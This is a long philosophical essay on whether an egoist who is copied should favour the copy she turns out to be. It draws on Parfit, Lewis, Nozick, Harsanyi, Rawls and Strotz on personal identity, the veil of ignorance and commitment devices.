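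Selfish copies don't fit that formula, so any translation has to change what they want. In the discussion of the bomb, a commenter proposed adding up the utilities the agent would have as each individual in the world. The total is 1 for Keep and 2 for Give, so anyone who adopts the proposal chooses Give and is no longer selfish. The commenter also acknowledged that the proposal becomes confusing when a utility function can't distinguish two agents who might decide differently.

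The same commenter suggested that someone who had already seen the bomb could commit herself from then on to a utility that counts only copies in that situation, which would lead her to take Right. Dai answered that she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that people probably can't commit themselves so firmly anyway. The choice between Keep and Give illustrates this different kind of selfishness. Suppose both women adopt a utility that counts only whoever hears the knock. The chooser keeps her unit, as a selfish woman would, but the other woman also wants the chooser to keep it, even though she herself loses 2 units as a result.

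An agent could also value selfish conduct for its own sake. If she totals both copies' units and adds a bonus of more than 1 to any history in which the chooser looks after herself, she will prefer Keep to Give. Dai allows that someone might value the existence of selfish agents in this way. Another commenter replied that the agent would then have to care more about how her copies decide than about what happens to either of them. This preference is coherent, but few egoists would say they have it.

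A researcher who works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that allows for imprecise probabilities, doubts that any translation is needed. Replying to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, the researcher describes agents that care only about their own observations but value all their copies symmetrically when several exist. The researcher thinks committing in advance to caring about one's copies is always sensible, and that failing to do so is irrational, like having inconsistent preferences about waiting. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. The comparison with waiting explains why an agent would want to remove the conflict beforehand, but it doesn't give the woman who has heard the knock a reason to give up her unit.

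*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would leave their successors as they are and so keep their properties over time. It sketches positive results for agents who maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. Extending such results to indexical utility would be hard, because Dai's egoist already knows before the knock that the chooser will have the same function *u* as she does, and for that reason she would rather someone else made the choice.

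## Is it reasonable to favour the copy one turns out to be?

After the knock, Dai's chooser can keep 1 unit for herself or give 2 to a woman with the same memories, character and values. She keeps it because she is the chooser and the other woman isn't. We can better judge whether that is a good reason if we know what she should have wanted before the machine copied her. Philosophers of personal identity were working on that question long before Dai described his egoist.

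### Dividing like an amoeba

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit discusses an operation imagined by David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. It is hard to say that he has died, because people have survived with half their brains destroyed, and he would have survived if just one of the transplants had worked. He cannot be only one of the two, since there is no more reason to choose one than the other. If he is both, then they are a single person, even though they might live at opposite ends of the earth and not recognise each other if they met.

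In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) concludes that what matters in survival is not identity but Relation R, the set of links between a person and someone later, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Ordinary identity is Relation R plus uniqueness, which means that only one later person is linked to you in this way. Parfit thinks uniqueness can't matter much, because a second survivor changes nothing in your relation to the first. Someone who feared division as much as death would be like someone who thought that a drug to double her remaining years would kill her. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side.

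Relation R connects Dai's egoist to both women who will wake up. If she accepts Parfit's view, she should care about both and prefer Give, which produces 2 units instead of 1. She does not need to work out her odds of becoming either woman.

It is less clear what the chooser should want afterwards. In Parfit's 1971 paper, a chain of continuity must run in one direction of time, so neither product of a division is continuous with the other. Relation R therefore connects the chooser to her own later self but not to the woman next door. If that relation is her only reason for special concern, she should keep the unit. On this reading, Parfit's view implies the reversal, although readers often take it as an argument for caring more about other people.

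Parfit describes a similar conflict. A man torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire is about to divide, and he decides that one of the resulting people will do the duty while the other follows the desire. Both will wake up with that intention. But the one with the duty will be as torn as the original man, and will ask why he should be the one to do it. If the desire is to elope with someone who wants only one companion, the two will compete for her, and the loser may do the duty grudgingly.

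### Concern that passes through the past

In another of Parfit's cases, a scanner on Earth sends a man's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. The scanner leaves the man alive but damages his heart, and he has a few days to live. The replica is continuous with the man as he was when he was scanned, but not as he is now. Parfit still thinks their relation contains almost everything that matters in survival. The dying man has to redirect his concern back through his own life to the scan, then forward through the replica's life.

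Parfit admits that this would be psychologically difficult and his view is especially hard to believe here. He defends it by pointing to sleeping pills that leave people awake for half an hour they won't later remember. Someone who solves a problem during that time has to write himself a letter, as if to another person. Parfit once found such a letter from himself. Yet nobody in that half hour thinks that the person who wakes the next morning will be someone else.

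If copies can redirect their concern like this, the chooser should value the other woman's units almost as highly as her own, and she should choose Give. Keeping the unit would give too much importance to a few minutes of separate life. But Keep would stop being a mistake after a long enough separation. Parfit accepts that a replica who has lived separately for forty years is a much poorer substitute for survival. In Dai's example, the chooser switches to Keep when she values the other woman's units at less than half her own. If her concern began equal and fell by two percentage points a year, that would happen after 25 years.

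The dying man's case is easier than the chooser's because the dying man gives nothing up. His replica's forty years might console him, but it is much harder to believe that he should trade his last three days for four extra days of the replica's life. *Reasons and Persons* doesn't show that concern redirected to a replica is strong enough to support such a trade.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Relation R holds across the branches of a divided person. It argues that, as a result, either Parfit's account of identity is circular, or Relation R fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of people branching is meaningless.

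Parfit also considers the Extreme Claim, that if identity consists only in physical and psychological continuity, nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about her own future. The Moderate Claim is that Relation R provides such a reason. He thinks both claims are defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. If the Extreme Claim is true, the chooser has no special reason to favour herself, and any general concern for people's welfare should lead her to Give.

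### Two women from the start

David Lewis tried to reconcile Parfit's view with the common-sense idea that identity matters. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages. On his account, when a person seems to divide, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac.

Parfit objected, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, that this gives some people the wrong survivor. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. The early stage of the man who dies has the right relation to those years, but the other man lives them. Parfit also found it strange to count one apparent person as two because of what happens later, and compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

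Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that the short-lived man couldn't have wanted exactly what Parfit supposed. Before the division, a single shared stage does the thinking for both men, so it can't want one thing for one of them and something else for the other. The closest they can come to "let me survive" is a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). The strong wish fails for both men if either dies. Lewis thinks the weak wish is the one that counts, because the long-lived man clearly has what matters in survival.

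He tests this with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Nobody continues the part of your life between that recording and the accident. If you would still be fairly satisfied with the policy, your wish to survive is mainly the weak one.

Before the copying, Dai's egoist can't want the unit for one of the two women rather than the other, because, in terms of Lewis's centred worlds, the marked stage belongs to both of them. A wish for at least one of them to do as well as possible favours Give, as does a wish for the largest total. After the copying, each woman has her own stages and can want something for herself alone, so the chooser can want Keep.

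In a sense, this explains away the reversal. The chooser hasn't abandoned a wish for her own benefit, because nobody could have had that wish before. But Lewis's account doesn't settle whether she should keep the plural wish now that she can have a singular one. If she does, Parfit's complaint applies again, because her wish will come true when the other woman gets the 2 units and she gets nothing.

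### A tie for closest continuer

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a later person is you if she continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If two later people continue you equally well, neither is you. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) explains that this view rules out division for persons, though not for human beings.

Suppose the machine leaves the original woman's body intact and builds a duplicate beside it. The original is then the egoist's closest continuer. An egoist who cares only about that woman wants her to keep the unit if she gets the offer, and wants the duplicate to give hers away. The original will gladly follow this plan, but a duplicate who is selfish in the same way won't, because her closest continuer is her own later self. On Nozick's view, the duplicate is a different person from the egoist, so her refusal isn't a change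 of mind.

If the machine instead destroys the original and builds two equally good copies, they tie, and the egoist has no continuer. She has nobody to be selfish about, so she is indifferent between Keep and Give. Each copy acquires a selfish preference only when she wakes up. It is hard to accept that the egoist has no continuer, since she would have had a future to care about if one of the copies had failed. Parfit discusses a related objection from Bernard Williams, that whether I wake up on Mars can't depend on whether scientists near Jupiter also build a replica of me.

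The table assumes that the egoist is equally likely to end up as either woman, where that makes sense.

| What she accepts | Before the copying | The chooser, after the knock | The reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation R matters and runs only forwards | Give | Keep | Predicted |
| Concern can also pass back through the copying | Give | Give, if the copying was recent | Condemned |
| Nobody has special reasons to favour herself | Give | Give | Condemned |
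| Two people shared the early stages | Give | Keep | Explained away |
| Closest continuer, and the original survives | Keep for the original, Give for the duplicate | Keep | Only the duplicate breaks the plan |
| Closest continuer, and the copies tie | Indifferent | Keep | A new preference, not a reversal |

On most of these views, Give is the better choice before the copying. The views differ mainly on whether the chooser has a good reason to favour herself once she exists.

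### Reasons to keep the unit

The simplest reason to favour the copy one turns out to be is that the two women no longer share experiences. Parfit writes of the man with the replica on Mars: "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing." The chooser can look forward to her own unit of pleasure. She can be glad about the other woman's 2 units, but she won't feel them.

The woman next door can say the same, so separate experiences don't make the chooser's pleasure more valuable than hers. They might still give each woman a reason to favour herself. Such a reason would be agent-relative, meaning that it depends on how the person who has it is related to whoever benefits. Suppose two parents are each trying to get their child into the last seat on a lifeboat. Each has a special reason to help their own child, but neither has to believe that the other child matters less. If selfish reasons work like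 this, the chooser can keep her unit and still accept that the other woman would be right to do the same.

Parents, however, can cite years of shared life as a reason to favour their own children. A minute after the copying, the chooser has the same past, character and plans as the other woman. Her relation to herself differs only in a minute's memories, control over one body and the ability to anticipate one set of experiences. Anticipation has to be the main reason for favouring herself, and Parfit raises the possibility that only a deep further fact of identity, which he thinks doesn't exist, could justify anticipating pain at all.

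Caspar Hare has defended a bolder view, on which everyone has experiences but only one person's are present. The chooser then wouldn't need an agent-relative reason, because she could say that an outcome containing a *present* pleasure is simply better.

But the other woman will claim the same presence for her own experiences. If each claim is true only from the claimant's standpoint, we are back to indexical utility, *u(w, i)*, and still need a reason to act on it. If only one claim is true, the egoist faces the further question, before the copying, of which woman's experiences will be present afterwards. The answer looks very much like the deep fact that Parfit rejects.

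### Is "it will be mine" a reason?

In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit imagines a man who cares more about what happens to him on future Tuesdays than on other days. He would choose severe pain on a Wednesday over mild pain on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because falling on a Tuesday doesn't make a pain worse. He then asks whether the fact that a pain will be *mine* is any better a reason to care about it more.

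Parfit first claims that personal identity just consists in other facts, such as the continuity of someone's brain and mind. If so, he argues, only those other facts can matter. Mark Johnston replied that identity could matter even if the facts it consists in don't. To show why he disagrees with Johnston, Parfit imagines that his spine is damaged and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can graft Parfit's head onto his twin's healthy body. Once Parfit knows that the resulting person will have his head and his twin's body, he knows what will happen. Asking whether that person will be "me" is then like asking whether seasickness counts as "pain" when you already know how it will feel.

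Parfit's argument is persuasive about the egoist before the copying. If she knows everything about the two women who will wake up, "which of them will be me?" may have no further answer. But the chooser waiting for the knock, like Lewis's gods, lacked a real piece of knowledge. She didn't know which of the two women she was, and she couldn't have found out by deciding how to use words. The argument therefore counts less directly against a copy who has found out which one she is than against an egoist who worries about which copy she will become.

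Other philosophers doubt that words like "I" are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and separately Ofra Magidor, argue that cases like Perry's supermarket are instances of a more general puzzle. A person can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, though they are the same man, and nobody concludes from this that the name "Clark Kent" is special. Perry's shopper may likewise have known about one man under two descriptions.

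If they are right, each copy's selfish wish is about one particular woman, and the chooser learns from the knock that this woman has the offer. She wanted Give beforehand only because this woman was as likely to receive the 2 units as to lose the 1. On this description her aim has stayed the same, and the remaining conflict is between two people devoted to different individuals. This makes the reversal less mysterious and weakens any defence of selfishness that relies on "me" to pick out a special kind of fact, but it doesn't show that the devotion is unreasonable.

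In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) strongly disputes Parfit's case for a more impersonal outlook, including the practical conclusions Parfit draws from his view of identity.

### Concern first, identity second

Parfit first asks what identity consists in, then whether it deserves our concern. Armstrong reverses the order and treats a theory of identity as a description of whom an agent cares about. For example, someone who thinks duplication destroys her will try to avoid being duplicated. Armstrong finds this preference mildly ridiculous but perfectly clear. Identity can also come in degrees if an agent gives partial weight to copies that are only similar to her.

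He thinks this solves some old puzzles. In one, a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but nothing of her student days. If memory makes people identical, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student. Identity can't work this way, but concern can, because the student can care about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer.

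Armstrong explains ordinary selfishness by evolution. Genes spread better if their carrier looks after its own future body. An identical twin has the same genes, but a person's decisions usually affect her twin much less than her own later self. For most of history each person also had only one future, so bodily continuity, memory, control and concern always went together, but copying separates them.

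This explains why people favour themselves but can't show that they should. Parfit points out that evolution would have produced special concern for one's own future whether or not it was justified, so the fact that everyone has it is no evidence either way. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, offer a defence of ordinary selfishness: a theory of rational concern that works for realistic lives may be good enough, even if it fails for teleporters, which may be impossible anyway. That could reassure most people, but it gives the copies no guidance.

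On Armstrong's view, no fact about identity could show that the chooser is wrong to keep the unit. His criticism of her, much like Dai's point about reflective consistency, is that an agent who wants her copies to cooperate but expects them to become rivals is inferior by her own standards. But stability can't be the only test of a good preference. Armstrong also mentions someone who places no value on any of her later selves, and who would soon die without anything having gone wrong by her own standards.

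Some ways of extending "me" to copies may therefore be better than others, as the reader who compared selfishness to the concept of a bird suggested. lackofcheese asked Armstrong how much you should care about each of two people who resemble you equally, and why you would value someone who resembles you only in worlds where you don't exist. Armstrong answered that there is no "should" here, only different values. He added that people might well change whom they care about. Someone whose future self joins a silly religion will usually still look after that self, but if a duplicate lived in a way she approved of more, she might decide that the duplicate was her true self.

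Parfit is less permissive. He compares attachment to one's particular brain and body to wanting to keep the same wedding ring rather than an exact replica. A mild preference of this kind may be reasonable, but he thinks a strong one would be irrational. By that standard, extreme physical selfishness is coherent but a poor extension of ordinary self-concern.

The best extension may also depend on what is at stake. Suppose a woman most wants to write a certain book. After the copying, both women want the book to exist, and Parfit notes that it would be pointless for both to write it. If the chooser cares more about the book than about writing it herself, she has good reason to help the other woman finish it. Pleasure is different, because only the person who feels it can enjoy it. Someone could therefore reasonably share her projects with her copy while still favouring her own pleasure over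 her copy's.

### Preferences over branches

A similar dispute arises about the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics. Price argues that rationality doesn't settle how a person should weigh the interests of her successors in different branches. He imagines a man who is making a decision that will affect a group of children, and who wants their total happiness to be as great as possible. The man expects to die before the results are known, but then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of the children.

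If he will still care about all the children, the news shouldn't affect his decision. If he will care only about the child he becomes, he has still learned little of importance, because he already knew there would be a child with that outlook. Price says this second kind of reincarnation isn't survival in any sense that matters here. The man could choose to favour the child he expects to be, but rational choice doesn't require it.

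Price's test applies to an even-handed person whose copies become selfish, because the copies no longer share her aims. It applies less clearly to Dai's egoist, who was selfish from the start and whose utility function never changes.

Another of Price's examples makes favouring oneself look less innocent. A man has lost his right leg, and a clinic offers to replace it. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and attach it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, and the staff will show him the consent form that "he" signed. Price finds this disturbing even if the man can be certain that he will be the one with two legs, and no less disturbing if the other ward is in a different branch of the universe.

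The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed that people should care about their successors in each branch in proportion to its quantum weight, which plays the role that probability plays in ordinary decisions. Price asks why weight should matter in this way. We usually give little thought to an unlikely injury because probably nobody will suffer it, but in the many-worlds view somebody suffers it however small the branch's weight. Greaves also suggested that sacrificing some of one's successors for the benefit of others is more like taking a personal gamble than like harming some people to help others. Price answers that the only "me" who matters to the decision is the one making it.

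Selfishness is easier to defend between the branches than in Dai's rooms. Once the branches have separated, the man with two legs can't help the man with none, so looking after himself takes nothing from the other man, whereas Dai's chooser can still give the other woman 2 units.

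## Does choosing before one knows who one is lead to equal concern for all copies?

Before the knock, neither woman in Dai's example cares about the other, yet both want the chooser to give up 1 unit so that the other woman can have 2. Someone who cared equally about both would want the same. The economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and John Harsanyi, in 1953, independently saw that this kind of agreement might explain what it means to judge a society impartially. If a self-interested person doesn't know which member of the society she will be, she has to take everybody's interests into account, because any of them might be hers.

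### An equal chance of being anyone

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a rich man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he knows he would be at best a minor official under socialism. This is only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose as though he had an equal chance of taking the place of each member of society, from the best-off to the worst-off.

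Suppose there are *n* people, and write *u*ᵢ(*w*) for the utility of person *i* in world *w*. If the man has a chance of 1/*n* of being each of them, his expected utility is

*W(w)* = (1/*n*) × [*u*₁(*w*) + *u*₂(*w*) + … + *u*ₙ(*w*)],

which is the average utility in *w*. He doesn't need to care about anyone else to rank societies this way. In the £10 example, a selfish woman with an even chance of waking in either room gives outcomes A (£10 to Room 1), B (£10 to Room 2) and C (£4 each) the same values as someone with average concern.

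It is less clear how much of this result comes from ignorance. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) separates two ideas of impartiality, not knowing who one is and treating everyone equally. He thinks the argument is worth having only if it derives the second from the first. The doubtful step is assigning equal chances, since someone who has no idea who she will be isn't logically forced to give every possibility the same probability. A woman who thought she had a 70% chance of waking in Room 1 would give the woman in that room a weight of 0.7 and the other woman 0.3.

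Harsanyi suggests that we can also read the equal chances as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This removes the doubt about probability, but equal concern then becomes an assumption instead of a result.

### Why Rawls refused to assign chances

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls similarly asked what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Original Position* calls his veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin". Harsanyi's chooser knows everything about everyone except which of them she is, while the people behind Rawls's veil don't even know their society's history or what anyone in it wants.

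Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if his people used probabilities at all. But he thought they had no evidence for any probabilities, and should instead pick the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Maximin favours C, where the worse-off woman gets £4, over A and B, where she gets nothing. In Dai's example, somebody gets nothing under both Keep and Give, so maximin alone can't decide. Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst position, which favours Give by 2 units to 1.

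Harsanyi thought it absurd to live by maximin. Someone in New York who did so would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane might crash. A woman about to be copied who followed maximin would choose a penny for each copy over £1 million for only one of them. Harsanyi also denied that people can avoid probabilities by not mentioning them. If you must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if he loses, your choice shows whether you treat his chances as at least even. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were almost certain.

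The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a view in between, keeping the equal chances but giving extra weight to the worse positions. For instance, a cautious woman might count her ½ chance of the £10 as if it were ¼. A is then worth 2.5 to her, so she prefers C, although she still ranks Give above Keep. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that assuming equal chances already gives the people behind the veil more information than Rawls's ideal of impartiality allows.

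That reply is weaker for copies. Rawls withholds information so that it can't bias how people judge their society, but a woman about to be copied isn't designing a society. She knows how many copies there will be, what they will want and what each will receive. She is behind Harsanyi's thin veil, and whether she should treat the two rooms as equally likely is the question Elga and Weatherson disagreed about in the Dr Evil case.

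### When the veil is real

Nobody has ever chosen from behind Rawls's veil or Harsanyi's, but Harsanyi briefly considers what would follow if someone had. He says that if your ancestor had voted to give the worst-off person undue priority, and you had lost a life-saving drug as a result, you would have a legitimate complaint against that ancestor.

With copying, such an ancestor actually exists. One woman chooses a rule, and the two women who wake up each continue her life and remember choosing it. They also don't have to pretend to be ignorant, because until the knock neither knows which of them will get the offer.

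Copying fits Harsanyi's thought experiment badly in one respect. His chooser will turn out to be exactly one person, but both women continue the woman who was copied, so she may prefer to add up what they get rather than average it. This doesn't matter if there are always two copies, because the sum is then twice the average. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the sum and the average can rank options differently only when the number of people varies.

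### When the number of copies varies

Suppose the copying machine has four beds and two settings. Setting P makes one copy, who gets 9 units. Setting Q makes three copies, who get 5 units each. How much the woman values each setting depends on who she thinks she might be and how much she thinks an empty bed is worth.

| How she chooses | P | Q | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each copy who exists | 9 | 5 | P |
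| Equal chance of each bed, with an empty bed worth 0 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 15/4 = 3.75 | Q |
| Equal chance of each bed, with an empty bed worth 4 | 21/4 = 5.25 | 19/4 = 4.75 | P |

The first row is the average. The second is the total divided by four, and since there are four beds under either setting, it always ranks them as the total does. More generally, let there be *N* possible people, of whom *n* exist, and let not existing be worth *c*. Her expected utility is

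(1/*N*) × [the sum of *u*ᵢ over those who exist + (*N* − *n*) × *c*],

which equals *c* plus 1/*N* times the sum of (*u*ᵢ − *c*) over those who exist. An extra person therefore improves matters only if her life is worth more than *c*. Philosophers call this view critical-level utilitarianism. Here the two settings tie when *c* is 3.

The first two rules also reproduce the two prices for the incubator coupon. A person who is sure to exist in each world pays up to 50p. If she could be either of two possible people, she has only a ½ chance of existing after heads, so she pays up to 67p, as a physically selfish person does.

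### Can the veil hide whether one exists?

In a footnote to his theory, Armstrong doubts that a veil of ignorance can extend to not knowing whether one exists. His doubt is understandable, because a person must exist to wonder whether she does.

But it isn't safe to assume that one exists whatever happens, either. According to *Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls*, Parfit thought this assumption made the veil unsuitable for choosing between, say, a thousand very happy people and a million slightly less happy ones. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland compare it to assuming that one will be a man and therefore favouring reserving offices for men. The notes add that people behind the veil can't choose rationally unless they assume that they will exist.

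That goes too far, as the table shows. The choice is possible once not existing has a value, but it is hard to say where that value could come from. In 1978, the philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to extend the veil of ignorance to possible people. According to *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, the main problem with this is that it requires us to think that people benefit from coming into existence.

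Armstrong's doubt is easier to answer if someone else chooses. The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested that the person behind the veil could act for a client who may never exist, much as people make decisions for possible descendants. Beluga's gnome is an adviser of this kind, so nobody has to doubt their own existence. But the gnome still needs to know what an empty cell is worth to his client.

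The woman about to be copied already exists, unlike a merely possible person. Three beds stay empty under Setting P, but this doesn't give her a 75% chance of dying, because the one copy who wakes up will continue her life. The average describes her prospects better than a lottery over beds does if she expects to be one of the copies, and the total does if she expects to be all of them. A drawback of averaging is that she would then prefer a single copy with 9 units to a thousand copies with 8.9 each.

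### Accidents of birth and life chances

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection to Harsanyi's approach in 1967. Suppose both copies want a prize that they can't share. The experimenter can give it to the woman in Room 1, or wait until both are awake and toss a coin for it. An observer who is equally likely to be either woman has a ½ chance of the prize either way, so Harsanyi's theory treats the two options as equally good. Diamond argued that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin, because it gives each woman a chance. Harsanyi answered that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone, which made a second lottery superfluous.

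Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, trace this dispute to the independence axiom. They distinguish identity lotteries, or "accidents of birth", which the observer only imagines facing, from outcome lotteries, or "life chances", which people actually face. Harsanyi requires the observer to obey the axiom for both kinds of lottery, and also when she compares a mixture of identities with a mixture of outcomes. She must therefore be indifferent between giving the prize away and tossing a coin for it.

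Grant and colleagues apply the axiom more narrowly. Each individual obeys it for outcome lotteries and the observer obeys it for identity lotteries. When she imagines being a particular person, she accepts that person's own ranking of outcome lotteries. They drop the requirement that she obey the axiom directly for outcome lotteries or for comparisons between the two kinds. What remains is enough to show that she values a situation at

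the sum, over all individuals *i*, of *z*ᵢ × φᵢ(*U*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is her chance of being *i*, *U*ᵢ is *i*'s expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function that converts it into the observer's own terms. If every φᵢ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's theory (with equal chances, the average). If the functions flatten out as utility rises, the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth.

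The next table uses the square root for φ, purely as an illustration, and an equal chance of being either woman.

| | Harsanyi | With square roots |
|---|---|---|
| £10 to Room 1 outright | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × √10 + ½ × √0 ≈ 1.58 |
| A coin toss for the £10 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5 | ½ × √5 + ½ × √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| £4 to each | ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4 | ½ × √4 + ½ × √4 = 2 |

The second observer likes the coin toss best and the outright gift least. She gives both women the same weight, as Harsanyi's observer does, but she also cares how their prospects compare. Equal chances of being each copy therefore lead to the average only if we also assume that the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable. In Dai's example it doesn't matter which observer is right, because 2 units for one woman is better than 1 unit for the other whatever increasing function the observer uses for both.

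Grant and colleagues also allow φ to differ between people, so the observer can account for how each person feels about risk. If one person faces gambles calmly and another dreads them, the observer might prefer to face a gamble as the calm one. Exact copies feel the same about risk, so she has no such reason to use different functions for them, and only the concern about fairness remains. A dislike of risk can even be a reason against using the coin. If everyone is very anxious about gambles and the observer hardly minds not knowing who she will be, she may prefer people's fates to be settled before they are born. Two anxious copies might likewise want the experimenter to decide, while they are still asleep, who gets the prize.

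### Comparing one life with another

Averaging utilities also requires a common scale. Harsanyi's observer must imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances, because it would be unfair to judge a dormitory's fish dinners by whether she herself likes fish. She therefore needs extended preferences, which rank being person *i* in situation *x* against being person *j* in situation *y*.

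Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would agree about these rankings. He reasoned that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so if I had your biology and your history, I would get the same utility as you do from any situation. Mongin objects that knowing how each life feels doesn't settle which one to prefer. In his adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be the poor, light-hearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both can understand the two lives perfectly and still disagree. Mongin shows that without agreement on extended preferences, each observer arrives at her own average, and these averages need not match.

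Newly made copies largely avoid the problem of comparing utility between people. Harsanyi says that such comparisons would "pose no problem" if everyone had the same utility function. Vickrey's version of the argument requires everyone to have the same preferences. Critics found this hard to accept for a real society, but it is true of exact copies when they wake up. A unit of pleasure for one copy is worth as much as a unit for another, since nothing in their tastes or histories could explain a difference.

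The problem returns as the copies live apart. Suppose the units are concert tickets, and the chooser can keep one or give the other woman two. On the first day they love music equally, so two concerts for the other woman are worth twice as much as one for the chooser. If ten years later the other woman enjoys a concert less than half as much as the chooser does, an impartial observer would prefer Keep. This comparison concerns how much the other woman would enjoy the concerts, whereas the weight *k* that each copy placed on the other's units measured how much she cared about the other. By then the two might also disagree about whose life is the better one to have, like the banker and the shoemaker, and would no longer have a shared standard to settle the question.

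### Does the chooser have to comply?

Suppose all these difficulties are resolved in favour of Give. We then know what a self-interested woman would choose before learning her role, but this doesn't yet give the chooser a reason to hand over the 2 units once she knows she isn't the other woman.

On Harsanyi's account, everyone has two sets of preferences. The personal set may favour oneself and one's friends, and the moral set is what remains after a serious effort to disregard one's own position. The personal preferences don't disappear, so the chooser can agree that Give is morally better and still want Keep. The knock gave her something to disregard, and she now needs a reason to make the effort. She can accept Harsanyi's definition of a moral judgment without contradicting herself even if she doesn't care about making one.

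Rawls requires the people behind his veil to consider whether a principle would be stable, meaning that people who grew up under it would willingly keep to it once they knew their place in society. He wanted them to do so out of a sense of justice and not only because it benefited them. A chooser with a sense of justice has a reason to choose Give, but that reason doesn't come from a utility function that counts only her own units. If she is a complete egoist, Give isn't stable in Rawls's sense, and anyone who took stability seriously would have to count that against it.

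If the woman did settle on Give before the copying, her agreement was real, so it avoids an objection that critics often make to social contract theories, that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone because nobody made it. The woman next door can tell the chooser, "We decided this", and the chooser will remember deciding it. This might move someone who cares about keeping her word, or who still thinks of the earlier woman's plans as her own. An egoist can answer that she decided on Give because it was the better bet for her, and that it stopped being so when she heard the knock.

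## What can an agent do about the conflict?

An egoist who foresees that the chooser will answer like this can prepare for it. Economists have studied such preparations since the 1950s, mostly in saving and spending. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man who plans the best use of a fixed stock of goods over many years. Even if everything turns out as he expected, he usually won't want to follow the plan later unless he discounts the future at a constant rate.

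The cause is much like that of the chooser's change of mind. Strotz writes that he might value drinking champagne next 26 September according to how far off the date is, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight tied to distance changes as the day approaches. Valuing the date as his birthday resembles devotion to the woman in Room 1, while valuing it by its distance resembles selfishness, with "now" in place of "me".

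Shefrin (2025) describes two changes of mind that economists study. Some people keep putting things off, while others plan which risks they will accept tomorrow, then think differently as events unfold. Dai's egoist is closer to the second group, because the knock, not the wait for it, changes her ranking.

Strotz thinks a man who doesn't notice the conflict will keep abandoning his plans and become a spendthrift. A man who does notice can either bind himself in advance or choose a plan that allows for his later disobedience. Suppose the egoist must pay 0.75 of a unit to be copied, and she judges the copying by the average of what her copies will get. If she assumes that the chooser will give, she expects 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and agrees. But the chooser keeps the unit, so the copying is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. An egoist who foresees this declines and gets 0, unless she can bind the chooser to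 give, in which case she agrees and gets 0.25.

### Binding the chooser

Armstrong lists several ways to control a future self. You can leave money in escrow, make a public commitment, tie yourself to the mast as Ulysses did, or change your own motives if you have access to them.

Escrow would work for Dai's egoist. She could leave a deposit that the two women will share equally, but only if the chooser gives. The chooser gains 1 unit by keeping, so her half must be worth more than 1 unit to her, and the whole deposit more than 2. If the scheme works, the women get the whole deposit back.

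Armstrong's last suggestion is that the chooser could just decide to be a consistent person and make the effort. This suggestion is more doubtful, and his own principle of consistency doesn't cover selfish copies. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that an intention doesn't bind a later self any more than endorsing a social norm binds other people. Ordinary resolutions often succeed, but he thinks they do so by changing what the later self wants. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym would feel bad about going home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. By the same reasoning, a promise would be enough for the chooser if breaking it made her feel more than 1 unit worse.

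Commitment also requires someone who can bind all the copies. Armstrong points out that on Sunday Sleeping Beauty can commit both her later selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten. The people in the incubator have no earlier self who could have committed them.

However, two copies with no shared past can commit themselves if they wake up before they know their roles. Both then prefer Give, so both would sign an agreement that binds the chooser to it. If they wake up already knowing their roles, they can't make this agreement, because the woman who hopes to receive the 2 units would sign but the chooser never would.

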